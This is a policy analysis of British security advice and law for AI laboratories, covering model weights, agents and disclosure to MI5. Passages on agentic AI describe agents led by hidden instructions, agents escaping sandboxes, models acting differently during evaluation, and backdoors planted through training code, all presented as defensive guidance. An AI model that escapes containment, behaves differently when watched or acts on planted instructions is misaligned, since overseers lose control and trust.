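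In 2023 MI5 was trying to alert tens of thousands of potentially vulnerable companies. If that means at least 20,000, even 1,000 reviews under the scheme would reach no more than 5 percent of them and would cost the government £2.5 million in grants.

The evidence that reviews work is thin. The government reported that 98 percent of participants in the pilot said they now knew enough to identify threats to their business, and that the same share promised to do more about security. It did not say how many companies took part or whether they kept the promise. The same announcement quotes the security minister as saying that 98 percent of businesses lack the knowledge to identify threats. The two figures could describe different groups, or the same companies before and after their review, but one may be a garbled version of the other. Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong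 endorsement* quotes satisfied participants and encourages other firms to apply, so it is weak evidence about the typical review.

According to NPSA, 39 percent of companies have only one protective security or cyber measure in place, and 55 percent do not screen new staff before hiring them. The announcement does not say which companies NPSA asked, but if close to half of AI start-ups hire people without screening them, a foreign state could place someone inside one without much difficulty.

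Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, criticised the government's wider effort against Chinese espionage and interference. Its *ISC China Press Release* (2023) called the resources "completely inadequate". The Committee found no evidence that the policy departments responsible for the more open forms of Chinese influence had the expertise to counter them. Universities had no point of contact in government for advice when the Committee was drafting its report, and officials had no full list of the sensitive research that needed protecting.

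The Committee published these findings in July 2023, four months after NPSA opened, and based them largely on earlier evidence, so they are not an assessment of NPSA's work. The criticism of policy departments still matters because NPSA's system for infrastructure relies on departments to identify what is critical. If the responsible department doesn't understand AI, it may not recognise which laboratory the country most needs to protect from theft.

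### Whether the advice should stay voluntary

Critics of voluntary advice can point out that it attracts the wrong companies. Founders who apply for a security review already know there is a problem and are prepared to spend money on it, while those who have never considered the risk won't apply, even though their companies are probably easier to steal from. Awarding places in order of application doesn't correct this.

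Companies also have too little incentive to protect themselves. If a foreign state steals an AI model and uses it to attack hospitals, the laboratory loses a commercial advantage, but patients suffer too. A sensible board will base its security spending on the company's own losses, so it may spend much less than the harm to the country would justify.

There are good reasons not to let NPSA make its advice compulsory, though. HEPI doubted that the government had the skills or resources to monitor and regulate cutting-edge research, and AI laboratories change their methods faster than most. A compulsory checklist could keep a laboratory's security staff working on outdated precautions. It would also cost a twelve-person start-up far more, relative to its size, than Google DeepMind.

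A better reason is that companies are more candid with advisers who have no power to punish them. The head of security at the example laboratory, for instance, is more likely to admit to such an adviser that forty people can copy the model weights. If its advisers became inspectors, MI5 would lose some of these conversations, which it needs to find out how foreign states are approaching companies. Giving a secret agency the right to inspect law-abiding businesses would also go much further than anything Parliament approved in 1989.

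However, companies could still be candid with NPSA if some security standards were compulsory. Parliament could keep NPSA as an adviser and give a separate regulator the power to enforce minimum standards. In aviation, accident investigators find out what went wrong so that others can learn from it, while a different body regulates the airlines. The difficulty would be deciding what NPSA could tell the regulator, since companies would stop talking to NPSA if it passed on everything.

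Such a regulator would need to cover only the companies whose losses would seriously hurt other people, so the advice could remain voluntary for most start-ups. Attaching conditions to public money, as ARIA does, is simpler and needs no new regulator, but it works only on companies that want the money, and the example laboratory gets its funds from its American parent.

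## What the security advice asks an AI company to protect

NPSA and the NCSC largely leave a company to decide which of its assets most need protection. Their main guidance for technology firms covers emerging technology in general, so an AI company has to work out how it applies to model weights, or to a research idea short enough to write on a whiteboard. The NCSC also publishes advice about AI, but most of it is for organisations that use AI or might face AI-assisted attacks.

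### The principles of Secure Innovation

NPSA and NCSC's *Secure Innovation* (2023) is the British part of a campaign that the Five Eyes countries share. New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, publishes the same principles in *Five Principles*. The British booklet is for the founders and leaders of start-ups, though its foreword encourages large organisations to use it too.

| Principle | Main advice |
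|---|---|
| Know the threats | Expect interest from foreign states, competitors and criminals |
| Secure your environment | Put someone on the board in charge of security, and build protection around the most valuable assets |
| Secure your products | Design security in from the start, and manage intellectual property |
| Secure your partnerships | Check investors, suppliers and collaborators, and decide what to share with them |
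| Secure your growth | Screen new staff, prepare for foreign travel and new markets, and plan for incidents |

The security lead should sit on the board so that directors consider security when they make business decisions. At the example laboratory, it isn't obvious which board that should be. As a director in London, the lead could insist on careful hiring there, but would also need a say in California if the American parent decides where to keep the model weights.

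Assets include people, premises, products, information and knowledge. NPSA and the NCSC advise a company to identify the assets it could not survive without, then consider who threatens them, how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. They accept that a small company can't protect everything against every threat. They recommend putting physical or virtual barriers around each critical asset and giving access only to trusted people who need it.

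This method ranks assets by their importance to the company, so it can rank an asset too low if its theft would mainly harm others. For example, a company might earn most of its revenue from an accounting model and nothing from an unreleased biology model. The accounting model would rank first, even if a thief could do far more harm with the biology model.

Screening should depend on the role and cover temporary and contract workers as well as permanent staff. The suggested checks include identity, employment history, criminal and financial records, and references. National security vetting, the government's own system of background checks, is suggested only for people who need access to classified government material. Most of the laboratory's engineers don't need that access, so the laboratory would have to rely on ordinary commercial checks for them.

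Because screening shows only what someone was like when they joined, the booklet also recommends watching for later changes in behaviour. It gives the example of an employee of an American agrochemical company who allegedly copied its intellectual property to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket to China. Monitoring travel, printing and memory cards might have caught this sooner. Other warning signs, such as changed working patterns, would be less useful at an AI laboratory, where many staff may work unusual hours before a model launch. The booklet recommends responding supportively to such changes, which is sensible because most will have innocent causes.

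Before working with a partner, the company should ask why it needs one, who that partner is, what it will share and how the contract protects it. NPSA gives investors similar questions, including whether a company already has high-risk investors whose presence could obstruct a later sale. If the laboratory's American parent had asked who was behind the Jersey fund, it might have discovered the foreign government. It could also have removed technical detail from the fund's monthly report. A contract would be a weaker protection, since a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit.

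The travel advice starts with whether a trip creates new risks. According to *National Protective Security Authority and Secure Innovation*, from the technology trade association techUK, separate guidance covers travel security and background checks in more detail. The booklet also reminds companies that export controls can cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and that foreign security laws may give a government access to data stored in its country or passing through it. The laboratory should therefore consider what the American government can legally obtain from the laboratory's data centre in the United States, even though the country is not generally regarded as hostile.

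Most of this advice is basic, because the intended reader may run a company of ten people. Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan* describes the accompanying online tool, which has 25 questions, takes five to ten minutes and is mainly for companies with up to 50 employees. A laboratory with several hundred staff has probably already done much of what the tool would recommend.

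### Trusted Research and university partners

Trusted Research gives similar advice to universities. NPSA warns researchers that foreign governments could use intelligence services and economic power to target their work. It advises them to find out who is really funding a project, consider whether the results could have military or repressive uses, and keep work for different partners separate.

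Both campaigns apply when the laboratory sponsors a doctoral student who spends two days a week in its office. Under Secure Innovation, the laboratory would screen the student and limit what she can open on its systems. Under Trusted Research, her supervisor would check the university's other partners, which matters if one of them resembles the Chinese institute in MI5's 2026 alert. The laboratory and the university would still have to agree who looks after her laptop and which of her results she can publish. She needs to publish to have a career, so a ban on discussing her work would make the sponsorship almost worthless to her.

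### Advice written for AI systems

In November 2023 the NCSC and foreign partner agencies published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The guidelines divide the work into design, development, deployment and operation, and cover protecting models from compromise or loss under deployment. That order suits a company that builds a product and then releases it. The example laboratory uses its models internally for months before any release, so it needs to protect them well before the deployment stage.

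The NCSC and the former science and technology department then wrote a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which the government announced in 2025. Security on Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’* reported that the code would form the basis of a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The resulting standard, EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for all kinds of AI systems, according to New Business. A hospital choosing a chatbot supplier can ask whether the supplier meets the standard, but the standard is much less useful for judging whether a leading laboratory could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

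Much of the official material from 2026 concerns attacks that use AI. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote an open letter to business leaders after AISI found that a new model, Anthropic's Mythos, was substantially better at cyber attacks than any it had tested before. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the recommended precautions were the same as for ordinary attacks. Boards should follow the government's code on cyber governance, and companies should get Cyber Essentials certification and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

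The warnings became more urgent during the year. In June the Five Eyes agencies said that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk within months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported that in November the NCSC told the country to prepare for such an attack within that time and judged China the best equipped to carry one out. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could now find. An AI laboratory is one of thousands of potential victims of these attacks, but its models may be among the tools that attackers most want.

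Neither NPSA nor the NCSC appears to have published guidance devoted to protecting model weights. NPSA's April 2026 list of digital guidance had an entry on AI, but it covered using AI in security systems and defending against AI-enabled threats. The closest equivalent is joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely, which the NCSC wrote with American and other allies. That guidance, which NCSC New Zealand (2024) announced in April 2024, includes brief advice on weights, such as isolating where a company stores them.

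Officials are still researching how to protect AI model weights. In January 2026 the science and technology department, AISI and the NCSC announced a joint programme on the problem (UK government, *Secure AI infrastructure*, 2026). They asked industry what worked, which threats companies considered most serious, where current protections fell short and what stronger ones would cost. Finished guidance would have to answer these questions, so a laboratory looking for official instructions in 2026 was likely to find them incomplete.

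### Model weights

An AI company's model weights are its easiest assets to identify and among the most damaging to lose. A hacker or a dishonest employee can copy them without removing the original, so the company might not notice for months.

Under Secure Innovation, the laboratory would list every copy of the weights in Britain and the United States, find out who could reach each one and remove anyone who didn't need access. If forty people could copy the weights and only four had a reason to, removing the others' access would be a large improvement at almost no cost. The booklet's advice on backups is harder to follow. It recommends regularly copying critical data and keeping the copies separate from the main system, to protect against ransomware or a fire. But each backup of the weights is another complete model that someone could steal, so the laboratory should keep few of them and guard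 each as carefully as the original.

A model also has to be on a large number of chips to do any work, so the laboratory can't simply lock the weights away. The UK government's programme may explore several ways round this:

- confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it
- cryptographic controls that make unauthorised copies harder to create
- attestation, or evidence that a machine is running exactly the approved software and weights
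- monitoring the fast connections between chips for signs that someone is moving data out

Some attackers may not need the file, because they may be able to learn about a model's training data or build an imitation of the model by asking it enough questions. The programme therefore also covers defences against this.

RAND, an American research organisation, offers a more precise way to judge a laboratory's protection than the British advice does. Its 2024 report on model weights identified 38 methods of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains that the report also defined five security levels. A board can use RAND's work to ask which attackers its defences would stop. The British advice to "restrict access" is good against all of them, but a director can't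 use it to judge whether the laboratory has done enough.

RAND warned that if AI improved quickly over the following years, laboratories would need to start investing immediately to be secure enough. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, pointed out that AI models would increasingly help attackers with few resources of their own. Protection that now stops everyone except a few states may therefore stop fewer attackers next year, even if the laboratory changes nothing.

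Outside testing creates another difficulty, because a laboratory that wants AISI or a private evaluator to examine an unreleased model has to give them some access to it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes matching the type of access to the risk and limiting how long the access lasts. For instance, a tester who only needs to ask the model questions does not need a copy of its weights.

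### Training code

The code that trains the laboratory's models is harder to secure than the weights because engineers change it every day. A thief could use it to copy the laboratory's methods. An attacker who altered it could do more harm by, for example, adding a hidden weakness to every later model.

The official advice on theft is to limit access and watch for unusual copying. The advice on tampering is to use security by design and check components from outside the company. New Business lists managing the risks of third-party models and tools among its standard practical steps, which matters because AI developers build on a lot of software written by others.

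An attacker can also recruit an employee. NPSA and the NCSC describe how criminals reportedly tried in 2020 to pay a Tesla employee to install malicious software at one of the company's factories. The plan failed because the employee reported it. A laboratory can't depend on every employee doing the same, so at least one other person should review any code change before it takes effect.

Reviewing code changes becomes harder as a laboratory automates its research. If AI models write most of the code, human reviewers may have far more to read and may start approving changes they don't fully understand. The laboratory could use a second model to check the first, but the two might share a weakness. General advice on secure software does not settle how much of this checking people should still do.

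### Research ideas in employees' heads

Some of the laboratory's most valuable knowledge is not in any one file. It might be a better way to train a model, or the discovery that an obvious method fails. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls such knowledge algorithmic insights.

The value of training methods can be estimated from the computing power they save. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a reduction by a factor of roughly 2.8 a year. A thief who obtained the ideas behind one such halving could train an equally good model with half the computing power.

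The report identifies 44 methods of attack, many of which need no hacking. An engineer may, for example, say too much at a conference or leave a screen visible on a train. The experts RAND consulted thought that recruiting insiders and other attacks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. This is a judgment rather than a count of thefts, but it fits the British cases, in which spies often began with a friendly message.

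NPSA's main contribution here is its advice on people. Besides Think Before You Link, it has campaigns on staff vigilance and on what employees reveal about themselves online. It also recommends a programme for preventing harm by insiders and recovering from it. This part of the British advice suits an AI laboratory well, since an engineer can recognise a false recruiter without any special knowledge of AI security.

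Security measures can't stop people from leaving. If thirty-five engineers moved to a rival in Singapore, they would take years of experience with them, even if they left every document behind. A contract can forbid them to disclose particular secrets, but it is hard to prove that someone had an idea because of a former job.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that fewer people understand the whole of an important method. They describe five levels of protection for ideas:

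| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and good industry practice, with little extra burden |
| 3 | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and supplier checks |
| 4 and 5 | Measures such as isolated, shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication |

The top two levels would restrict researchers from talking to colleagues on other projects, which is partly how they solve problems, and some would leave for a company that allowed it. RAND doesn't recommend a level, and accepts that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Level 3 seems a reasonable minimum for the example laboratory, because it addresses dishonest insiders and organised criminals without imposing military-style security on the office.

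Automation also changes this problem because when a model proposes an experiment, the idea is in a log from the start. The laboratory can restrict access to a log much more easily than it can stop two colleagues talking at lunch, but a hacker who got in could copy a year of ideas in an afternoon.

### Computing sites

The laboratory rents space in data centres, so other companies' staff guard the doors and repair the machines. An intruder or a bribed technician might remove a drive or attach a device to the network, and a saboteur might only want to cut the power.

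NPSA publishes separate guidance for data centre owners and their customers, and advises both to have their own plans for managing risk. An AI company that uses a data centre therefore shouldn't assume that the operator has dealt with everything. It should ask who can enter the server room, who can administer the machines remotely and what happens to broken drives. NPSA and the NCSC also warn against treating physical and cyber security separately, since a well-configured computer is still at risk in an unlocked room.

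The protections the laboratory can get depend largely on what the operator will agree to. A large customer can insist on a separate locked area, but the laboratory may never learn who all the subcontractors are. The laboratory could put the same requirements in its British and American contracts, but a British adviser might never find out whether the Californian operator met them.

Confidential computing would reduce the need to trust the operator because, in principle, even someone who controls the building could not read the weights while the model runs. The UK government lists improving it as a research aim, including making it more resistant to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. The laboratory should therefore treat it as an extra protection and still check who has access to the server room.

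### AI agents with access to internal systems

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, without a person approving each step. The example laboratory's agents need access to some of the same systems as its engineers. The agents may do damage by mistake, or because an attacker has hidden instructions in something they read.

The strictest official advice came in May 2026, when the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. It also warns that an attacker could turn an agent into an insider threat that still appears to work normally.

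The example laboratory could not follow this advice without giving up a large part of its research method, since training the next model is about as sensitive a task as it has. It could still reduce the risk in ways the guidance describes, such as guarding against what security specialists call a confused deputy. For example, a contractor who is not allowed to read the training code could get a summary of it by asking an agent that has access. To prevent this, the laboratory needs to check the permissions of the person asking as well as the agent's.

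The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is more useful to such a company, because it is aimed at organisations that expect their agents to act with considerable autonomy. The agency published it after several incidents in which AI systems had done things that nobody authorised. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and where possible should block every network connection that an agent doesn't need. Each agent should have:

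- its own identity, separate from those of human users
- only the permissions its task requires, with passwords and digital keys that expire quickly
- a protected record of what it does, which staff can examine as it happens and afterwards
- a means of stopping it immediately, including by cutting its connection to the model

The NCSC suggests starting with experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, before letting agents run overnight. It also sets out four levels of network restriction, from unlimited access to no access, with the model running locally. The strictest level would suit a test of a dangerous new model but would be impractical for an agent that needs outside data.

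The agency recommends several layers of isolation because agents might find a flaw in the sandbox and get out, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026. Monitoring also has limits. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Having a person approve every action can catch some mistakes, but the laboratory would lose much of the speed that made agents attractive. The NCSC leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept.

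Both sets of advice may soon be out of date. The NCSC was still writing formal guidance when Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported on the interim version. In October the Cabinet Office said the NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving agents, which might spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

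### Where a laboratory would need government help

The British advice mostly describes what a company can do with its own money and staff. RAND's work suggests that this won't be enough against the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government involvement. They advise companies to plan early for work that takes a long time, such as constructing secure buildings and vetting staff.

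A third RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), considers how the American government could provide that help. It compares three schemes with enforceable standards and a fourth that relies on voluntary cooperation. It rates the voluntary scheme lowest for security, because companies would adopt it unevenly, though this scheme also places the least burden on them. It suggests that the voluntary scheme could still include access to government penetration testing and government vetting of staff.

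Britain's arrangements are closest to the voluntary approach, but its published advice to start-ups includes neither of these as a general service. Vetting would be more valuable to the example laboratory, since commercial background checks are unlikely to reveal that an applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. However, the state would then hold intimate information about hundreds of people who work for a private company, and some good engineers would refuse to be vetted.

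### What an adviser would find out

If the laboratory followed all this advice and asked an NPSA adviser to review the result, the adviser would probably see a list of its most valuable assets, with the location of each copy of the weights and the number of people who can access it. The adviser might also learn which jobs the laboratory considers most sensitive, which investors it worries about and how it would respond to a break-in. This information would give the adviser a good idea of how well the laboratory guards its weights.

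The adviser would seldom need to know what the models can do. Deciding how much protection a model needs is a partial exception, because a model that could help someone attack a power station needs stronger defences than one that does accounts. An adviser might therefore reasonably ask whether an unreleased model has dangerous abilities. A yes or no would usually be enough to choose the defences, so the adviser would not need the test results.

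Advising a laboratory on its agents would bring an NCSC adviser closer to its research. To judge whether the agents' permissions are too broad, the adviser might see how many agents the laboratory runs and which systems they can change. That would show that AI was doing some of the research, but not how much faster it was making the work, since a thousand agents that tidy data could speed it up less than ten that design experiments.

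The best evidence of how far AI is speeding up a company's research would be in the records that the NCSC tells companies to keep. If each agent has its own identity and a complete log, the company holds much of what an official would need to estimate the speedup. But an adviser doesn't need to read what the agents did to confirm that the logs exist and that nobody can alter them.

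## What a company may tell MI5 and where the information may go

An adviser may never need to read the example laboratory's logs, but British law makes it easy for the laboratory to hand them over if it chooses. The law gives the laboratory much less control over what happens to the information afterwards, and very few ways of finding out.

### Permission to tell MI5

Section 19(1) of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* allows any person to disclose information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for the purposes of that agency's functions. Under section 19(6), such a disclosure does not breach a duty of confidence or any other restriction on disclosure, "however imposed". A company counts as a person, so it can give MI5 a document it promised a customer to keep secret. An engineer can also tell MI5 about work that her contract forbids her to discuss.

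The government's explanatory notes to the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* show that section 19 replaced several narrower permissions in earlier Acts, including one for official statistics. HMRC, the tax authority, now relies on section 19, and its *Information Disclosure Guide* says staff can disclose what an intelligence agency requests once the agency gives a basic explanation of why it needs the information. A company could reasonably ask MI5 for the same explanation, though section 19 doesn't entitle it to one.

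Section 19 permits disclosure but does not require it. If MI5 asked the laboratory how much of its research was being done by AI, the laboratory could decline to answer without giving a reason.

The permission also depends on why someone discloses the information. If a company's chief executive sent MI5 a year of research logs to win favour with ministers, that would not serve any of MI5's functions, and a customer whose secrets were in the logs might still be able to sue. Section 19 does not specify how sure the sender must be that MI5 needs the material. HMRC avoids this uncertainty by waiting for an explanation, but someone who volunteers information has to guess whether MI5 needs it.

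NPSA is part of MI5, so section 19 covers what a company tells NPSA's advisers. It also covers what a company tells the NCSC, because section 21 counts GCHQ's advisory work as one of its functions. But section 19 does not cover disclosures to the police or AISI. An engineer who reports a problem to AISI, the public body that best understands AI models, therefore has less legal protection than one who reports it to MI5. Courts sometimes excuse a breach of confidence that served the public interest, but she could not be sure before reporting the problem that a court would excuse hers.

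### What can still hold a company back

Under section 20, nobody may use section 19 to bypass data protection law or the main secrecy rules in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. These secrecy rules mostly affect telecommunications companies, which may not reveal certain warrants.

Data protection law matters more to the laboratory, but it applies only to information about identifiable living people, so it restricts a report about an engineer far more than a report about an AI model. The law has exemptions for national security and crime, so the laboratory could name a suspected spy, but it would struggle to justify sending the personnel files of the suspect's whole team.

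American law may be a bigger obstacle. An Act of the British Parliament can't excuse the parent company in a Californian court for breaking a promise of secrecy to American customers or investors. The main US statute on trade secrets protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence, but only if they report to American officials or a lawyer. US export controls might also cover technical details of an unreleased model. A careful London manager would therefore ask the parent's lawyers before sending anything technical, and they might take weeks to reply or refuse.

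Commercial fears, even unfounded ones, may also stop the laboratory from sharing information. It cannot take back what it discloses, and a leak about an unreleased model could help competitors or move the parent company's share price. If its public statements have been more cautious than its internal reports, it has another reason to withhold those reports.

### What MI5 may do with facts given for advice

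Under section 19(2), MI5 may use information obtained for one of its functions for any of the others. For example, a company's head of security might tell an NPSA adviser that forty people can copy the model weights, and name them so that the adviser can suggest whose access to remove. If a spying investigation later involves one of those people, MI5's investigators may use the list. They would hardly need section 19(2) for this, because protective advice and counter-espionage both serve the same function, protecting national security.

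The 1989 Act does not stop MI5's advisers from sharing information with its investigators. NPSA is not a separate body in law, so information an adviser passes to an investigator hasn't left MI5.

However, section 19(2) permits reuse only for another of MI5's functions, and economic planning is not one of them. MI5 could use facts from an advisory visit, such as the location of the laboratory's servers, if one of the laboratory's models escaped and endangered the public. The laboratory would probably welcome that use.

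### Published promises of confidentiality

NPSA does not appear to have published any specific assurance about trade secrets that companies share with its advisers. Its *Privacy statement* covers only its website and concerns personal data, such as the name and job of someone who fills in the enquiry form. NPSA may share that data with government departments, the police and other organisations where this is lawful and "necessary and proportionate for the proper discharge of our statutory functions". It also warns that people send data over the internet at their own risk.

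The promises to people who report threats are more direct, but they differ from each other. On its web page *Report suspicious activity to MI5*, the government promises to treat everything confidentially and mentions no exceptions. On its contact page, MI5 promises to keep information confidential unless the sender agrees otherwise, "or exceptionally if there is a need to share it" with bodies such as the police. MI5's version is safer to rely on because it matches what the law allows.

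A written promise from MI5 to the laboratory would also be weak in law, because section 19(6) protects MI5's own disclosures as well as disclosures made to it. If MI5 promised to keep a figure secret and then gave it to detectives who needed it to catch a serious criminal, it would not have breached any duty of confidence.

MI5 has a practical reason to keep its word, since its advisers depend on companies being candid. That reason probably protects the laboratory more than any wording on a website, but it protects routine details better than alarming ones. For example, an adviser who learned that a model had tried to escape would have strong reasons to tell someone.

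### Where MI5 may send the information

Section 19(3) lets MI5 disclose information for the proper discharge of its functions, to prevent or detect serious crime, or for criminal proceedings. Section 2(2)(a) of the 1989 Act lists the same three purposes but requires the disclosure to be necessary. Section 20(1) keeps that stricter duty in force.

MI6 may also disclose information "in the interests of national security". MI5 lacks this ground, but the difference is small because protecting national security is already MI5's main function.

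| Recipient | Likely ground | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Serious crime or criminal proceedings | An engineer is selling model weights |
| Home Secretary or Prime Minister | The Director General's power to report on MI5's work | Thieves have copied an advanced model |
| AISI | National security | MI5 needs experts to assess what the stolen model can do |
| A regulator | National security or serious crime | A data centre operator is ignoring a foreign intrusion |
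| Another company | National security | The same hackers may be in a supplier's network |

No recipient has a general right to MI5's information. If a regulator asked for details of the laboratory's finances to make its own work easier, MI5 would have to refuse unless one of the permitted purposes applied.

These limits apply to MI5, and the Act does not set out what a department may do with information after receiving it. MI5 can ask a recipient to check before sharing anything further, and secrecy law discourages leaks. The laboratory would still find it hard to trace its information beyond the first recipient, and neither Act requires MI5 to tell the laboratory that it has shared the information.

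### Whether MI5 could reveal that the laboratory is ahead

Suppose MI5 investigates a break-in at an AI company and reads the research logs that the intruders copied. The logs show that AI does 60 percent of the company's research, although the company has publicly put the share at 20 percent. MI5 obtained the figure properly, because it needed to read the logs to assess the damage. It may pass the figure on only if the disclosure serves a permitted purpose.

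The Director General could very probably give the figure to the Prime Minister and the Home Secretary under the power to report on MI5's work. MI5 could also give it to AISI if it needed help to judge how much the theft had advanced a foreign state's research. The AI Threat Assessment Centre is part of MI5, so it could use the figure without MI5 disclosing it to another body.

MI5 would find it harder to justify giving the figure to the business department. If the department wanted it for an economic forecast, passing it on would not protect national security. A misleading figure alone would not justify telling financial regulators either. Companies have no general duty to publish how fast their research is going, so understating it is not a crime in itself. It could involve serious crime if, for example, the directors were hiding the progress so that they could buy out other shareholders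 cheaply.

MI5 could therefore tell some people that the laboratory was further ahead than it had said, but not just to correct the record. A minister who learned the true figure would also find it awkward to use, because if the minister challenged the laboratory with it, the laboratory might work out where it came from, as might the intruders if they were watching.

### Why freedom of information requests would fail

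The Freedom of Information Act lets the public ask for information that public authorities hold, but it does not cover MI5. Section 23 of the Act also exempts MI5's information in other departments' files. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, explains in its guidance *Section 23* that the exemption applies to anything a security body supplied, directly or indirectly, and anything that "relates to" one. The department does not have to show that publication would do harm, and it generally does not have to weigh the public interest.

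A department can also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds anything. If a journalist asked the Home Office whether MI5 was investigating the example laboratory, even a "no" would reveal that MI5 had no interest in the company. The guidance allows a department to give the same refusal every time if a change in its answer from one year to the next would reveal whether it held anything.

The exemption has limits. In the ICO's example, the Cabinet Office could not refuse to say whether it held information about a meeting between the Prime Minister and supermarket bosses that was mainly about competition, because nobody would expect the security bodies to be interested in it. A request for MI5's advice to Burnham before his conversation with Amodei and Hassabis would be different, since MI5 has publicly said that AI concerns it.

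Departments should also consider separating MI5's material from the rest of a document. A tribunal did this with legal advice about a British drone strike in Syria and found that part of the advice fell outside section 23, but the applicants still did not get that part because other exemptions applied. Similarly, if someone asked for a ministerial briefing on the laboratory, AISI's own test results might fall outside section 23, but the department could still withhold them on grounds of commercial confidentiality or under section 24, which ICO's *Section 24* describes as covering national security material that section 23 does not.

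If a minister certifies that information came from a security body or relates to one, the certificate is conclusive proof that section 23 applies. Once a record is twenty years old and in the National Archives, the exemption is no longer absolute and the public interest has to be weighed. For a document that MI5 gave a department in 2026, that means the late 2040s.

Two other routes are open in theory. MI5 has to answer requests under the Environmental Information Regulations, subject to exemptions, so a neighbour of the laboratory's data centre could ask MI5 what it knows about the centre's effect on the environment, though the local planning office would be a better place to start. Individuals can also ask MI5 for the personal data it holds on them, for a £10 fee, and can appeal if it refuses on national security grounds. The laboratory has no such right, because information about a company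 is not personal data.

### Official secrets and security clearances

Secrecy also applies to what MI5 tells the laboratory. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, to disclose certain official information without authority. This Act is separate from the older secrets Acts that Parliament replaced in 2023.

The rules on passing on information from MI5 depend on who received it. An MI5 officer might tell the head of security in confidence that a foreign service wants the laboratory's training code. The head of security would commit an offence by passing this on without authority if the disclosure was damaging and he knew, or had reason to believe, that it would be. A minister can put someone whose work is closely connected with the intelligence agencies under a stricter rule by formally notifying them. They can then commit an offence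 by disclosing anything about security or intelligence that they learned through that work, even if the disclosure does no damage. In 2002 the House of Lords held, in the case of the former MI5 officer David Shayler, that people under this rule could not argue in their defence that the disclosure was in the public interest.

None of this makes the company's own research an official secret. If the company tells MI5 that AI does 60 percent of its research, it can still publish that figure the next day. It would have to be much more careful about revealing what MI5 had asked or what MI5 thought of the answer.

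Staff usually need a security clearance to receive the more sensitive briefings, and the government grants it after checking their background. According to the *National Security Vetting Data Processing Privacy Notice* (2023) from UKSV, the government's vetting agency, MI5 is an independent controller of the data for some of these checks, so it decides for itself how to handle that data, within the law.

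Security clearances can limit what colleagues may tell each other. The head of security in London might hold a clearance when the chief executive in California does not. The head of security could then know why the training code needs better protection but not be allowed to tell the chief executive, who controls the budget. MI5 could solve this by authorising a short version of the explanation for the parent company's board, but the board would have to take much of it on trust.

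### What Parliament can see

MPs cannot easily find out how far ahead the laboratory is. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but ministers may withhold some of it, and the Prime Minister can require the Committee to leave sensitive passages out of its reports. The law also restricts the Committee's work on current operations. If the Committee did find out, it might be unable to tell the rest of Parliament.

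The committees that deal with AI policy have no special access to intelligence. One of them, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that decisions about which AI risks society should accept must rest with a government "accountable to Parliament". MPs can hold ministers to account for those decisions only if they know roughly what ministers knew. If MI5 warned ministers that a laboratory was moving unusually fast and they did nothing, MPs on these committees would probably never find out.

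MI5 has good reasons to keep individual cases secret, since a published account could help a foreign spy and embarrass a company that was right to come forward. Publishing totals seems much less harmful. Without identifying any company, MI5 could report how many AI companies volunteered information in a year and how often it passed such information to AISI.

### The head of security reports a suspected insider

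The laboratory's head of security notices that a contractor has downloaded far more research logs than his job requires. The contractor has also told a colleague that a friend at a foreign investment firm pays his rent. Both facts may have an innocent explanation.

On its contact page, NPSA asks people to report information about threats through MI5's online form and to use NPSA's own form only for advice. MI5 reads every message but does not promise to reply, and nobody watches the form continuously. A head of security who already knows an NPSA adviser will probably telephone the adviser as well.

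Section 19 lets him report the contractor without breaching the contractor's agreement with the company or any customer's confidentiality clause. Because the report contains personal data, he should send only what MI5 needs to assess the suspicion, such as the contractor's name, the download records and the colleague's account. The American parent may require its lawyers to approve any contact with a foreign government, which for them includes MI5. Ideally, he would settle this with them before there is a suspect.

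If MI5 found that the friend worked for a foreign intelligence service, it could open an investigation. If the friend worked for a private competitor, MI5 could pass the case to the police as a possible serious crime. If the contractor had only been curious, MI5 would have no reason to continue.

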